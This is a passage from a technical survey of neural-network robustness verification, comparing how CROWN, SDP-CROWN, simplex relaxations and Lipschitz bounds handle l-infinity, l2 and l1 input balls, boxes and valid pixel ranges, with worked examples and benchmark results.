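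With n neurons the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be up to √n times too conservative. The same function with n neurons, −ReLU(x1) − … − ReLU(xn), shows how much depends on the norm:

| Unit ball | True minimum | CROWN's bound | Both for n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −n | −n/2 − n/2 | −784 and −784 |
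| ℓ2 | −√n | −n/2 − √n/2 | −28 and −406 |
| ℓ1 | −1 | −n/2 − 1/2 | −1 and −392.5 |

The constant −n/2 is the same in all three rows because the intervals are the same. Only the other term, which concretization computes, depends on the shape of the ball. Using the same intervals doesn't loosen the bound for the ℓ∞ ball, since that ball is the box and the attacker can reach its worst corner.

In a real network, the weights mix the pixels before the first ReLU, so an ℓ2 ball of inputs becomes an ellipsoid of pre-activation values. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* calculates that if the ellipsoid's axes are parallel to the coordinate axes and have half-lengths d, the corners of its bounding box are ‖d‖2/‖d‖∞ times as far from the center as the ellipsoid's farthest point. This ratio is √n when all n half-lengths are equal and close to 1 when one is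 much larger than the rest.

ℓ∞ balls lose something too, because a weight matrix usually turns a box into a shape that is not a box. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing the best ℓ∞ bounds that any relaxation of one neuron at a time can give. The smallest successful attack was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could certify.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training verifiable networks, excludes the ℓ2 norm, arguing that the shape of the ball is hard to track through a linear layer and a ReLU. It adds that a verifier would have to replace an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 with the whole space of images. That is true of IBP, which stores only intervals. CROWN uses the ball both for the pre-activation bounds and in the last step, and ignores it only when relaxing the neurons.

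### SDP-CROWN: the same slope with a better constant

Semidefinite programming (SDP) avoids this loss by optimizing over a matrix that represents the products of pairs of neuron values, so it can express a limit on the combined size of those values. But a layer of n neurons needs about n² unknowns, and the running time grows roughly as n³. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons.

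SDP-CROWN takes only one formula from this theory. It keeps the slopes that α-CROWN has found and recomputes the constant, so that the bound has to hold on a ball and no longer on the whole box. Let z be the pre-activation values of a layer, in a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, and let c be the coefficients that the backward pass has brought to the layer's outputs. Theorem 4.1 states that for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

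c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h(g, λ) for every z in the ball, where

h(g, λ) = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖2²) + (1/λ) Σ φ_i²],

φ_i = min{c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0}.

Chiu and colleagues derive this from a semidefinite relaxation, but there is a shorter derivation. The constant has to lie below c·ReLU(z) − g·z everywhere in the ball. Inside the ball, ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖2² is non-negative, so subtracting λ/2 times this quantity cannot raise the expression. The result is a sum of functions, one for each z_i, and each consists of one parabola for z_i ≥ 0 and another for z_i ≤ 0. Minimizing each function over all real z_i contributes −φ_i²/(2λ), and collecting the terms gives h.

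Each layer needs only one λ. Any positive value gives a valid bound, and a verifier can search for a good one by gradient ascent. For fixed slopes, h is concave in λ, so every local maximum is global.

When the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives

h = −ρ‖min{c − g, g, 0}‖2,

with the minimum taken in each coordinate. α-CROWN's constant in this case is −ρ‖min{g, 0}‖1. For α-CROWN's slopes the vectors inside the two norms are equal, so SDP-CROWN in effect replaces an ℓ1 norm with an ℓ2 norm. In the two-neuron example c = (−1, −1) and g = (−0.5, −0.5), so the constant rises from −1 to −0.707. Concretization subtracts another 0.707, as before, and the result is −1.414, the true minimum.

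The √n in the theorem is the largest possible ratio of an ℓ1 norm to an ℓ2 norm. The theorem applies only to a single ReLU layer whose input ball is centred at zero, where the constant improves by at most a factor of √n. The final bound improves by less because the concretized term stays the same. In the example with 784 neurons, the constant improves 28-fold and the final bound improves 14.5-fold, from −406 to −28. Chiu and colleagues have no formula for the gain in deeper networks or for other centres, and rely on experiments for those cases.

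When the centre of the two-neuron example moves to (0.5, 0.5), SDP-CROWN is no longer exact with CROWN's slopes. The true minimum is now −2.414. CROWN's upper lines have slope 0.75, and its bound is −2.561. SDP-CROWN with the same slopes gives −2.436 at its best λ. If the slopes in g are changed from −0.75 to −0.7, Theorem 4.1 gives exactly −2.414, so the best slopes for the ball can differ from the best slopes for the box. Theorem 4.1 allows any slopes, but SDP-CROWN as tested takes them from α-CROWN.

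#### Through several layers

SDP-CROWN follows the usual backward pass but replaces the constant at every ReLU layer, which requires a ball containing that layer's pre-activation values. The ball's radius is the input ball's radius ε multiplied by the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. This radius is large enough because a matrix stretches any vector by at most a factor of its spectral norm, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two points.

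The centre should be the network's own pre-activation values at the clean input. The formula printed in the appendix multiplies the clean input by the weight matrices but leaves out the ReLUs, so it can give invalid bounds. For example, in a network with one neuron per layer and weights of 1, a clean input of −1 and a radius of 0.5 mean that the first ReLU always returns 0. The second pre-activation value is therefore 0, but the printed formula puts it between −1.5 and −0.5.

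Chiu and colleagues also give a three-layer example in which ordinary bound propagation gives −2 and SDP-CROWN gives −1.414. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compute the ordinary method's hidden intervals with IBP, which returns [−2, 2] for both neurons of the second layer. Concretizing over the ball gives [−1.414, 1.414], and with those intervals plain CROWN also reaches −1.414.

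### Networks with small Lipschitz bounds

The crude method from the start of this section subtracts L·ε from the margin at the clean input, where the Lipschitz constant L bounds how fast the margin can change. It works like Murray's certificate without the rounding term. The naive way to get L is to multiply the spectral norms of the layers, replacing the last layer's weight matrix with the difference of its two relevant rows.

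In the two-neuron example this gives the exact answer, −1.414, because the calculation uses the ℓ2 norm throughout and never forms a box. However, it ignores signs, so it also gives −1.414 for ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) on the same ball, although this function is never negative. CROWN and SDP-CROWN can both get the correct minimum of 0 by using lower lines with slope zero.

Chiu and colleagues compared the methods on the first 200 test images for each of nine networks. They had retrained all nine to keep the product of spectral norms small, by first training a network normally and then training a new one to imitate its outputs with a penalty on the norm. An attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin, gave the upper limits. Four of the networks show the range of results, in per cent of images verified:

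| Network and radius | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Naive Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

GCP-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, along with cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that link several neurons. Chiu and colleagues gave its cut generator the true ℓ2 constraint. On the MLP, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, GCP-CROWN beats SDP-CROWN by 8.5 points but takes 173 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 for SDP-CROWN. With so few neurons, branch and bound can make up for a loose relaxation. On the large networks, GCP-CROWN runs out of time.

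The MLP also provides the best evidence for where the looseness comes from. LP-All, the method of Salman and colleagues, relaxes each ReLU separately, but it solves the relaxed problem with an optimizer and computes the tightest hidden intervals that such relaxations allow. When Chiu and colleagues gave it the exact ℓ2 ball as its input constraint, it verified only 9%. BM-Full, a full semidefinite method, verified 53% with the same ball and hidden intervals, at about 0.3 hours per image. The two methods differ only in their relaxation, so the gap cannot come from the treatment of the input ball or the quality of the intervals.

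The 53% conflicts with a later result, however. *Affine-Image Propagation* retests this MLP in 2026 with the same radius and reportedly the same settings, and lists an upper limit of 50.5%. A valid proof and a successful attack cannot both exist for the same image, so either the settings differ or one of the figures is wrong. A few points either way would not change the comparison with LP-All.

A better Lipschitz constant helps only a little. LipSDP, which computes one by semidefinite programming, raised the naive result from 29% to 30.5% on the MLP and from 36.5% to 38.5% on CNN-C. This suggests that most of the loss comes from using a single constant, even a tight one, for the whole input space.

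The retraining makes these networks unusually easy to verify with Lipschitz bounds, and also with SDP-CROWN, which computes the radii of its hidden balls from the same spectral norms. It also lowers accuracy. The MLP classifies only 79% of the MNIST images correctly, which is poor for such an easy dataset. Controlling the Lipschitz constant is still the usual way to get deterministic ℓ2 guarantees. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, note that recent ℓ2 training methods rely on Lipschitz bounds and specialized architectures. Their own method works with other architectures. During training, it searches for an attack inside the ℓ2 ball and runs IBP on a small box around that attack. The box does not cover the ball, so a low training loss does not prove robustness, and a verifier still has to check the finished network.

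### Networks trained without Lipschitz control

On ordinary networks the spectral norms are large, and their product soon becomes too large to be useful. *Affine-Image Propagation*, by largely the same group as SDP-CROWN, tests five such networks. The naive Lipschitz bound verifies no images on any of them, and SDP-CROWN verifies far fewer than the upper limits.

It attributes the looseness of bound propagation to two causes. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of pre-activation values with a larger, simpler one. Functional loss comes from using a linear bound that is not the best one for the simpler set, as with the inherited slope in the off-centre example. At a single layer, all of α-CROWN's loss is geometric, because some choice of its slopes gives the exact minimum over the box.

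A ball can also enclose a layer's values loosely. One example is a layer with two inputs in the unit ℓ2 ball and weight rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), a matrix that Chiu and colleagues use as an illustration. The pre-activation values fill a tilted ellipse with half-lengths 1.618 and 0.618 and an area of 3.14. The smallest enclosing disc has an area of 8.22. The appendix gives its radius as 1.53, which is too small because the second neuron alone reaches 1.58. The axis-aligned ellipse computed by the rule in the same appendix has an area of 5.08, and the bounding box has an area of 4.47, so the box is the tightest of the three. Chiu and colleagues therefore extend SDP-CROWN to the intersection of an axis-aligned ellipse with the box, and the 2026 tests on ordinary networks use this stronger version.

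The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the tilt by describing the pre-activation values as z = Wx + b, with x in the previous layer's ball or ellipsoid. This description is exact for the first layer. The derivation above still works with small changes. Each neuron gets its own λ_j, and the verifier needs an upper bound σ on the sum of λ_j(z_j − ẑ_j)² over all allowed z. If D is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-lengths and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λ_j, the tightest σ is the largest eigenvalue of M = DWᵀΛWD.

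Enforcing this eigenvalue condition exactly would again require solving a semidefinite problem, which takes a lot of computation. The original SDP-CROWN in effect uses the squared spectral norm of WD times the largest λ_j, which discards most of the structure of W. The new method uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which no eigenvalue of M exceeds the largest sum of absolute values along a row. Rescaling the rows and columns can lower this bound, so the verifier optimizes the scaling too. The bound is tight when the off-diagonal entries are small or mostly zero. This suits convolutional layers, where two inputs interact only if some filter window covers both. The verifier also optimizes the slopes freely and no longer takes them from α-CROWN.

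The results, again on 200 images per network and in per cent, are:

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
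| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

On CNN-A-Adv, the original SDP-CROWN does worse than β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, so SDP-CROWN's large lead in 2025 depended on the retrained networks. The affine-image version takes 20 to 25 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 networks, about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. In these tests it represented the tilt only at the first layer. Among the variants compared, freeing the slopes tightens the bounds, keeping the tilt tightens them further, and optimizing the scaling gives the tightest bounds.

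On the Lipschitz-trained networks, the hidden balls were already nearly tight, and the gains are smaller. On ConvLarge for CIFAR-10, the percentage verified rises from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branch and bound, which is two percentage points below the limit. On the MNIST MLP, where GCP-CROWN had performed best in 2025, the new method verifies 44% without branch and bound and 49.5% with it.

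### ℓ1 balls and probability simplices

ℓ1 balls fit their bounding boxes even worse than ℓ2 balls do, but they have few corners, and this makes a different remedy possible. An ℓ1 ball in n dimensions has 2n corners, one for spending the whole budget on brightening each pixel and one for darkening it. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, therefore give each pixel two variables, one for each direction, and write the ball as x0 + εMz. Here M subtracts the darkening variable from the brightening one, and z lies in the simplex of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to at most 1. A linear function on a simplex takes its minimum at a corner, so the last step picks the smallest coefficient, or zero if none is negative. This reproduces the dual-norm formula.

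The improvement is in the upper bound on each neuron. Every point of a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. A ReLU applied to a linear function is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values at the corners. For a neuron with weights w and bias β this gives

ReLU(w·z + β) ≤ ReLU(β) + Σ z_i [ReLU(w_i + β) − ReLU(β)].

The right-hand side is linear in z and equals the neuron's value at every corner of the simplex, so no valid linear upper bound can be lower anywhere in the simplex. Together with the ReLU itself as the lower bound, it gives the exact convex hull of the neuron's inputs and output. CROWN's upper line depends on z only through w·z + β, and in general it is exact only at the corners where this value is smallest or largest.

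In the two-neuron example on the unit ℓ1 ball, CROWN's lower bound is −1.5. The new upper bound on each ReLU is its brightening variable, and these variables sum to at most 1, so the new lower bound is −1, the true minimum. It remains −1 for any number of neurons, including 784, where CROWN gives −392.5.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the geometry with the neuron ReLU(2z1 + z2 − 1.25), whose value at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25. CROWN's upper line gives 0.5625 there, and the new bound gives 0.375. They also compare an earlier relaxation, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) built into a fast verifier. This relaxation also covers a neuron together with its inputs, but it assumes that the inputs fill a box. It therefore has to allow for the corner (1, 1), which is outside the simplex, and gives 0.875 at the midpoint. It can also need exponentially many inequalities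 per neuron, whereas a simplex needs a single upper bound.

Each later layer needs its own simplex. A ReLU layer's outputs are non-negative, and their sum is a convex function of the layer's input, so the sum reaches its maximum over the input simplex at a corner. The verifier evaluates the sum at each corner, divides the layer's outputs by the largest value, α, and multiplies the next layer's weights by α to compensate.

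This enclosure can be very loose. If 100 neurons are each at most 1 and their sum is at most 50, the simplex still allows a single neuron to reach 50. CROWN's upper line, which uses each neuron's interval, may then be better. Singh and colleagues take a weighted average of the two upper bounds for each neuron and tune the weights by gradient ascent. Each evaluation takes about as much compute as two backward passes of CROWN.

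In tests, Simplex Verify ran for the same time as an optimized bound-propagation baseline with CROWN's upper lines, about 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image. On a small CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, it verified 48.0% of images, compared with 33.6% for the baseline, the largest gain in the tests. On an MNIST network with radius 0.35, the share rose from 31.0% to 44.6%. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network it rose only from 10.8% to 13.4%, which would be consistent with an enclosure that loosens with every layer.

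Solving the same relaxation to optimality with Gurobi verified 48.6% of images on the small CIFAR-10 network, at 23 seconds per image, so a better solver would add almost nothing. The relaxation is still far from exact, since attacks failed on 73.5% of the images. All the methods used the same hidden-layer intervals, which Singh and colleagues had computed with the baseline, so the figures measure the effect of the new upper bounds only in the final pass. Using the new bounds to compute the intervals as well might improve the results further.

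In the supplement, Active Set, a solver for the box-based relaxation, verified 45.5% on the same small network. Relaxing each neuron together with its inputs therefore gives most of the gain over CROWN's upper lines, even without the simplex shape. Using the simplex adds 2.5 points and is about a hundred times faster.

Simplices also arise without an ℓ1 ball. If a classifier represents a text by the average of its word vectors, the word frequencies form a point in a simplex. Singh and colleagues verified a classifier of food photographs paired with recipes, where the attacker could replace the recipe with any text from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The verified share rose from 17.9% to 42.2% on one network and from 8.0% to 32.8% on another, where the upper limits were about 85%. On a third network, where attacks succeeded on most inputs, both methods verified about 1%.

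Affine-image SDP-CROWN also has a version for every ℓp ball, but for p < 2 its constants do not use the ball's sharper shape. For an ℓ1 ball, the formula is the same as for the ℓ2 ball of equal radius, which contains the ℓ1 ball, and only the last step uses the ℓ1 norm. In the 784-neuron example, the best bound this method can give over the unit ℓ1 ball is −14.5. This is much tighter than CROWN's −392.5, but the simplex relaxation gives the exact value of −1.

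## Boxes, and balls cut off by the valid input range

A box gives each coordinate x_i its own interval [l_i, u_i] and lets the coordinates vary independently. By the rule for products, the minimum of a linear function over a box is the sum of its minima over the intervals. The term a_i·x_i is smallest at l_i when a_i is positive and at u_i when a_i is negative, so

minimum of a·x + b = Σ_{a_i>0} a_i·l_i + Σ_{a_i<0} a_i·u_i + b.

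The other common form uses the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the half-widths r = (u − l)/2:

minimum of a·x + b = a·c + b − Σ |a_i|·r_i.

For the maximum, l and u swap in the first form, and the minus sign before the sum becomes a plus in the second. The second form is the earlier formula for an ℓ∞ ball with unequal radii.

Both forms need one pass over the coefficients. The second is convenient when the lower and upper bounds have the same coefficients, as in the first hidden layer, because both bounds then use the same a·c and weighted sum of half-widths. It needs more care with rounding, though. With three significant digits, for example, the interval [0.101, 0.202] has centre 0.1515, which rounds to 0.152, and half-width 0.0505. The rounded box therefore starts at 0.152 − 0.0505 = 0.1015 and leaves out the end point 0.101. The verifier has to round the half-widths up far enough to cover the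 error in the centre.

### How benchmarks specify inputs

Most solvers read their problems from files in the VNN-LIB format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them use it every year in VNN-COMP, the field's main competition. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to a property by constraining the inputs and outputs of a network stored in a separate file. The solver proves the property by showing that no input meets all the constraints. The input constraints usually set a lower and an upper bound on each element, using inequalities such as `(assert (<= X[0,2] 1.0))`, and together they form a box.

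Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. It can describe several networks at once and refer to hidden layers, but its arithmetic is the same as in version 1.0, with sums and products but no norms or absolute values. An ℓ2 ball would still take only one inequality, Σ(x_i − x0_i)² ≤ ε². An ℓ1 ball is awkward because it takes 2^n linear inequalities in the n inputs, one for each pattern of signs. The simplex form from the previous section needs only one inequality besides the sign constraints, but it adds a layer in front of the network. Roy and colleagues object to a similar workaround, merging several networks into one file, because the solver then verifies a different file from the deployed one.

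Version 2.0 also requires a number type for each input. The type `real` explicitly allows the solver to ignore floating-point rounding, which many solvers do anyway.

The rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* allow "or" as well as "and" in the input constraints, so a single problem can cover several boxes. The benchmarks show how much a box can express:

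- The vision transformer benchmark uses ℓ∞ balls of radius 1/255 around CIFAR-10 images.
- VGGNet16 ranges from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 input values. The benchmark picks the pixels in advance, so these sets are boxes with zero width in the other coordinates. An attacker who could choose the pixel would have a set that is not a box.
- A benchmark on the wear of aircraft parts varies between 2 and 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40%.

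LSNC-ReLU is an exception. It concerns a controlled system whose states lie in a ring c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is a learned Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should decrease as the system settles.

For 2026, the VNN-COMP website again asks for VNN-LIB files, without specifying a version. The organizers' workshop in January 2026 covered both.

The file lists the intervals' end points, so ε does not appear in it. Whoever writes an ℓ∞ problem for images can clip the intervals to [0, 1] beforehand, so the verifier does not need the valid range as a separate input.

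### Splitting a box

Boxes also suit branch and bound on the input, because cutting a box across one coordinate gives two smaller boxes, while cutting a ball doesn't give two smaller balls. MathWorks documents that the α,β-CROWN settings file for ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, turns on this kind of splitting. Halving each of the five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of 784 pixels would give 2^784, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split on hidden neurons.

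Splitting helps only if the verifier recomputes the coefficients. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 has a true minimum of 0 on [−1, 1]. CROWN's lower line for the ReLU is x, so the linear bound is x/2 and its minimum is −0.5. If we cut the interval at zero but keep this bound, the left half still gives −0.5. The ReLU is stable on each half, so recomputing the coefficients gives −x/2 on the left and x/2 on the right, and both have a minimum of 0.

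### The attacker's room to move

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so only the part of the ball inside that range contains valid images. Concretizing over the whole ball is sound, but it also covers invalid images, such as the three worst cases found earlier for the running example.

Let m_i be the distance that pixel i can move in the harmful direction before it reaches the edge of the range. This is x0_i if a_i is positive and 1 − x0_i if a_i is negative. Moving a pixel the other way uses up budget and raises the bound, so the attacker only has to choose the sizes d_i of the harmful moves:

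largest drop = max of Σ |a_i|·d_i, subject to 0 ≤ d_i ≤ m_i and ‖d‖p ≤ ε.

With a = (2, −3, 1, 0.5) and x0 = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the room is m = (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5). For ε = 0.3 the results are:

| Ball | Sizes of the moves | Drop | Lower number | Without the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| ℓ2 | (0.25, 0.10, 0.12, 0.06) | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| ℓ1 | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 1.30 | 1.10 |

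In the ℓ∞ row, the intersection of two boxes is a box, so each pixel moves by min(ε, m_i) and the formulas at the start of this section apply. The new box is [0.2, 0.8] × [0.6, 1] × [0, 0.5] × [0.2, 0.8]. Its end points give 0.4 − 3 + 0 + 0.1 + 3.25 = 0.75. The linear bound at the new centre is 2.35, so the second form also gives 2.35 − 1.6 = 0.75. Combining the new half-widths with the old centre, x0, would give the wrong answer.

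#### The ℓ1 ball

Over an ℓ1 ball, each unit of budget used on pixel i lowers the bound by |a_i|. The best attack is therefore greedy. It moves the pixel with the largest |a_i| to its limit, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. This is optimal because shifting budget from a pixel with a smaller |a_i| to one with a larger |a_i| that still has room to move always lowers the bound further. In the example, the attacker moves pixel 2 by 0.1 and pixel 1 by the remaining 0.2, which lowers the bound by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

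Sorting the coefficients takes on the order of n log n steps for n pixels. A selection algorithm can find the cut-off without a full sort, in time proportional to n.

The unrestricted ℓ1 formula is always too pessimistic at large radii. Zhang and colleagues' average ℓ1 radius on the MNIST network was 1.882, and the formula allows a single pixel to change by that full amount, although no pixel can change by more than 1.

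#### The ℓ2 ball

Without the range, each pixel moves in proportion to its coefficient. With the range, the same holds for every pixel that has not reached its limit:

d_i = min(t·|a_i|, m_i),

with one multiplier t for all pixels. To see why, note that ε² − ‖d‖2² is non-negative for every allowed d. Adding 1/(2t) times this quantity to the drop therefore gives an upper bound:

Σ |a_i|·d_i ≤ ε²/(2t) + Σ (|a_i|·d_i − d_i²/(2t)).

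Each term in the last sum is a parabola in d_i with its peak at t·|a_i|, so on the interval from 0 to m_i it is largest at min(t·|a_i|, m_i). If t makes the norm of these moves exactly ε, the added quantity is zero and the moves reach the upper bound, so they are optimal. If the norm stays below ε even when every pixel with a non-zero coefficient is at its limit, the ball doesn't restrict the moves, and moving those pixels to their limits is optimal.

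We can find t by fixing the pixels that exceed their limits and rescaling the rest. In the example, the unrestricted solution has t = 0.3/3.775 = 0.079 and would move pixel 2 by 0.24, so we fix that pixel's change at its limit of 0.1. This leaves a squared budget of 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 for the other three pixels, whose coefficients have norm 2.291. The new multiplier is √0.08/2.291 = 0.123. No other pixel exceeds its limit, so the drop is 0.3 + √0.08 × 2.291 = 0.948. If another pixel had exceeded its limit, we would have fixed it too and repeated the step.

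This procedure never has to release a pixel it has fixed. Fixing a pixel at its limit frees some of the budget it would have used, so t can only rise, and a pixel that was over its limit stays over it. Each round takes one pass over the pixels, and a few rounds are usually enough, though there can be up to n. Sorting the pixels by m_i/|a_i|, the value of t at which each one reaches its limit, guarantees on the order of n log n steps.

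A binary search on t is often more practical on a GPU, because it needs no sorting and can handle all the neurons of a layer in parallel. It can also stop early without invalidating the proof, since the upper bound on the drop holds for any positive t. In the example, a rough guess of t = 0.1 gives a lower bound of 1.0375, while the exact value is 1.0519. For 1,024 neurons and 784 pixels, 30 steps of the search process about 24 million coefficients, about 3% of the number of multiplications in one propagation step.

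#### Clipping the worst case is unsound

Clipping the worst-case input for the whole ball to [0, 1] gives the correct minimum for the ℓ∞ ball, but it can give too high a value for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Clipping discards the budget that the blocked pixel could not use, while an attacker would use it on other pixels. In the example, clipping gives 1.28 for the ℓ2 ball and 1.70 for the ℓ1 ball, but the true minima are 1.05 and 1.30. A proof that relied on the clipped values would be invalid, whereas in an attack algorithm the same mistake only makes the attack weaker.

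#### Sub-boxes

The same methods work for a ball cut off by any box, including the sub-boxes that input splitting produces. If x0 lies outside the sub-box, the attacker starts from the point of the sub-box nearest to x0, and reaching that point already uses part of the budget ε. If that point is more than ε from x0, the sub-box does not touch the ball and the verifier can discard it.

### From smallest attack to largest drop

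These algorithms come from work on attacks. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observed that the main attack methods then clipped their results to the valid range. They instead replaced the classifier with its linear approximation at x0 and computed the smallest change that would flip the label while keeping the input within [0, 1]. They proved that this takes on the order of n log n steps for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

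Hein and Andriushchenko fix the change in score and minimize the norm, while concretization fixes the norm and maximizes the change in score. The two problems have the same family of solutions and differ only in the stopping rule. For ℓ2, Hein and Andriushchenko increase the multiplier until the score has changed enough, and a verifier increases it until the norm reaches ε. For ℓ∞, concretization is easier because the radius is known, which makes sorting unnecessary. The last line of their printed ℓ∞ algorithm moves the pixels in the wrong directions, but the proof above it has the correct ones.

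With the valid input range imposed, the problem may have no solution. In the running example, the linear bound's minimum over valid images is 0.25, at (0, 1, 0, 0), so no valid image brings it to zero. Without the range, the same coefficients gave an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.31. For a real network, a positive bound proves nothing about inputs outside the set for which the verifier computed the coefficients.

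### How much the range gains

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, report that including the valid input range raised their lower bounds by 20% on average. These bounds are certified radii, not CROWN margins. Their method computes the distances from x0 to the planes that bound the surrounding region where the ReLU network is exactly linear, and to the decision boundary inside that region. The label cannot change within a radius equal to the smallest of these distances. When they include the range, they measure the distance only to valid images on each plane, so each distance stays the same or increases.

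The 20% figure is given without a dataset or norm, but the accompanying comparison covers ℓ2 radii for fully connected networks with one or ten hidden layers on MNIST, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST. Croce and colleagues had trained these networks to keep the planes far from the data. A better relaxation can increase the certified radius much more than including the range does. On one MNIST network with a single hidden layer, their method certified an average radius of 0.22 with the range included, while a convex relaxation by Wong and Kolter certified 0.69. On the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, both methods reached 0.69.

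A rough calculation suggests what to expect for other norms. About four fifths of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are completely black and can only get brighter. If the signs of the coefficients were random, half of these pixels, or 40% of the image, would be unable to move in the harmful direction. If the magnitudes were also unrelated to brightness, the coefficients stayed fixed, and the remaining pixels had enough room, the ℓ∞ drop would shrink to 0.6 of its former value and the ℓ2 drop to √0.6, or about 0.77. The radii would then grow by 67% and 29%. The ℓ1 drop would hardly change until the budget exceeded the distance a single pixel can move. Colour photographs have fewer pixels at the edge of the range, so they should gain less at small radii.

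In a verifier such as CROWN, the valid input range can also narrow the pre-activation bounds and so tighten the relaxations. Without a shortcut, this requires solving the restricted problem for every hidden neuron. Croce and colleagues use a shortcut for their planes that can be adapted here. They first compute all the unrestricted distances, which takes little time, and go through them in ascending order. Because an unrestricted distance never exceeds the restricted one, they can stop once the smallest restricted distance found is below the next unrestricted distance. Similarly, a CROWN-type verifier can start with the dual-norm formula and skip the restricted problem for every neuron that this formula already proves stable.

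### Applying the range in current libraries

The auto_LiRPA documentation describes the class for ℓp balls without mentioning a valid range for ℓ2 or ℓ1, and the *Quick Start* example passes only the norm and the radius. This leaves open whether the code applies a range. Users can check with the running example, written as a network with a single linear layer. For the ℓ2 ball, auto_LiRPA should return 1.05 if it applies the range and 0.87 if it does not.

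Users can account for the valid input range by writing a perturbation class whose "concretize" method runs one of the algorithms above. That method already accepts auxiliary information, which could include the range's limits.

Another way is to put a layer in front of the network that clips every pixel to [0, 1], which takes two ReLUs per pixel. Clipping never moves a pixel further from x0, so this layer maps the ball exactly onto its valid part. But the layer is nonlinear, so the verifier has to relax it. In the example, pixel 2 ranges over [0.6, 1.2] in the ℓ2 ball, and the upper line for its clipped value is 1 + s(x − 1), with a slope s between 0 and 1. CROWN's usual rule sets s = 1, which ignores the clipping and gives 0.87 again. With s = 0 the result is 1.01. α-CROWN can tune the slope, and at s = 0.27 it reaches the exact value of 1.05.

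This is another form of the intersection formula from the first section. The slope s splits the coefficient of pixel 2 into −3s for the ball and −3(1 − s) for the box, and the best split gives the exact minimum. The best split differs between neurons, so the result is exact for all of them only if the verifier tunes the slopes separately for each one.

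## Adding linear constraints to the input set

Many input sets are neither balls nor boxes. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and its sides can run at any angle to the coordinate axes. Verifiers also generate linear inequalities of their own as they rule out parts of a box. In both cases concretization becomes the problem

minimum of a·x + b, for x in the box with g·x + h ≤ 0,

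with one inequality for each constraint. This is a linear program (LP), and standard solvers find the exact answer. They are fast enough for a final margin. To tighten the hidden neurons as well, a verifier has to solve two such problems per neuron, possibly in each of millions of subproblems. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, replace the LP solver with a sorting procedure that runs on a GPU. Their method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

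### Where the constraints come from

Some constraints are part of the specification. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) verifies a speed limit for a spacecraft approaching a dock, where one octagon limits the position and another limits the velocity. The smallest box around an octagon includes four corners that the spacecraft never enters.

Other constraints come from a failed proof. Suppose a verifier tries to prove f(x) ≥ 0 on a box, and the linear lower bound a·x + b is negative in one part of it. The bound still proves the property wherever a·x + b ≥ 0, so a counterexample can only lie where a·x + b ≤ 0. The verifier can keep this inequality as a constraint on both halves when it splits the box.

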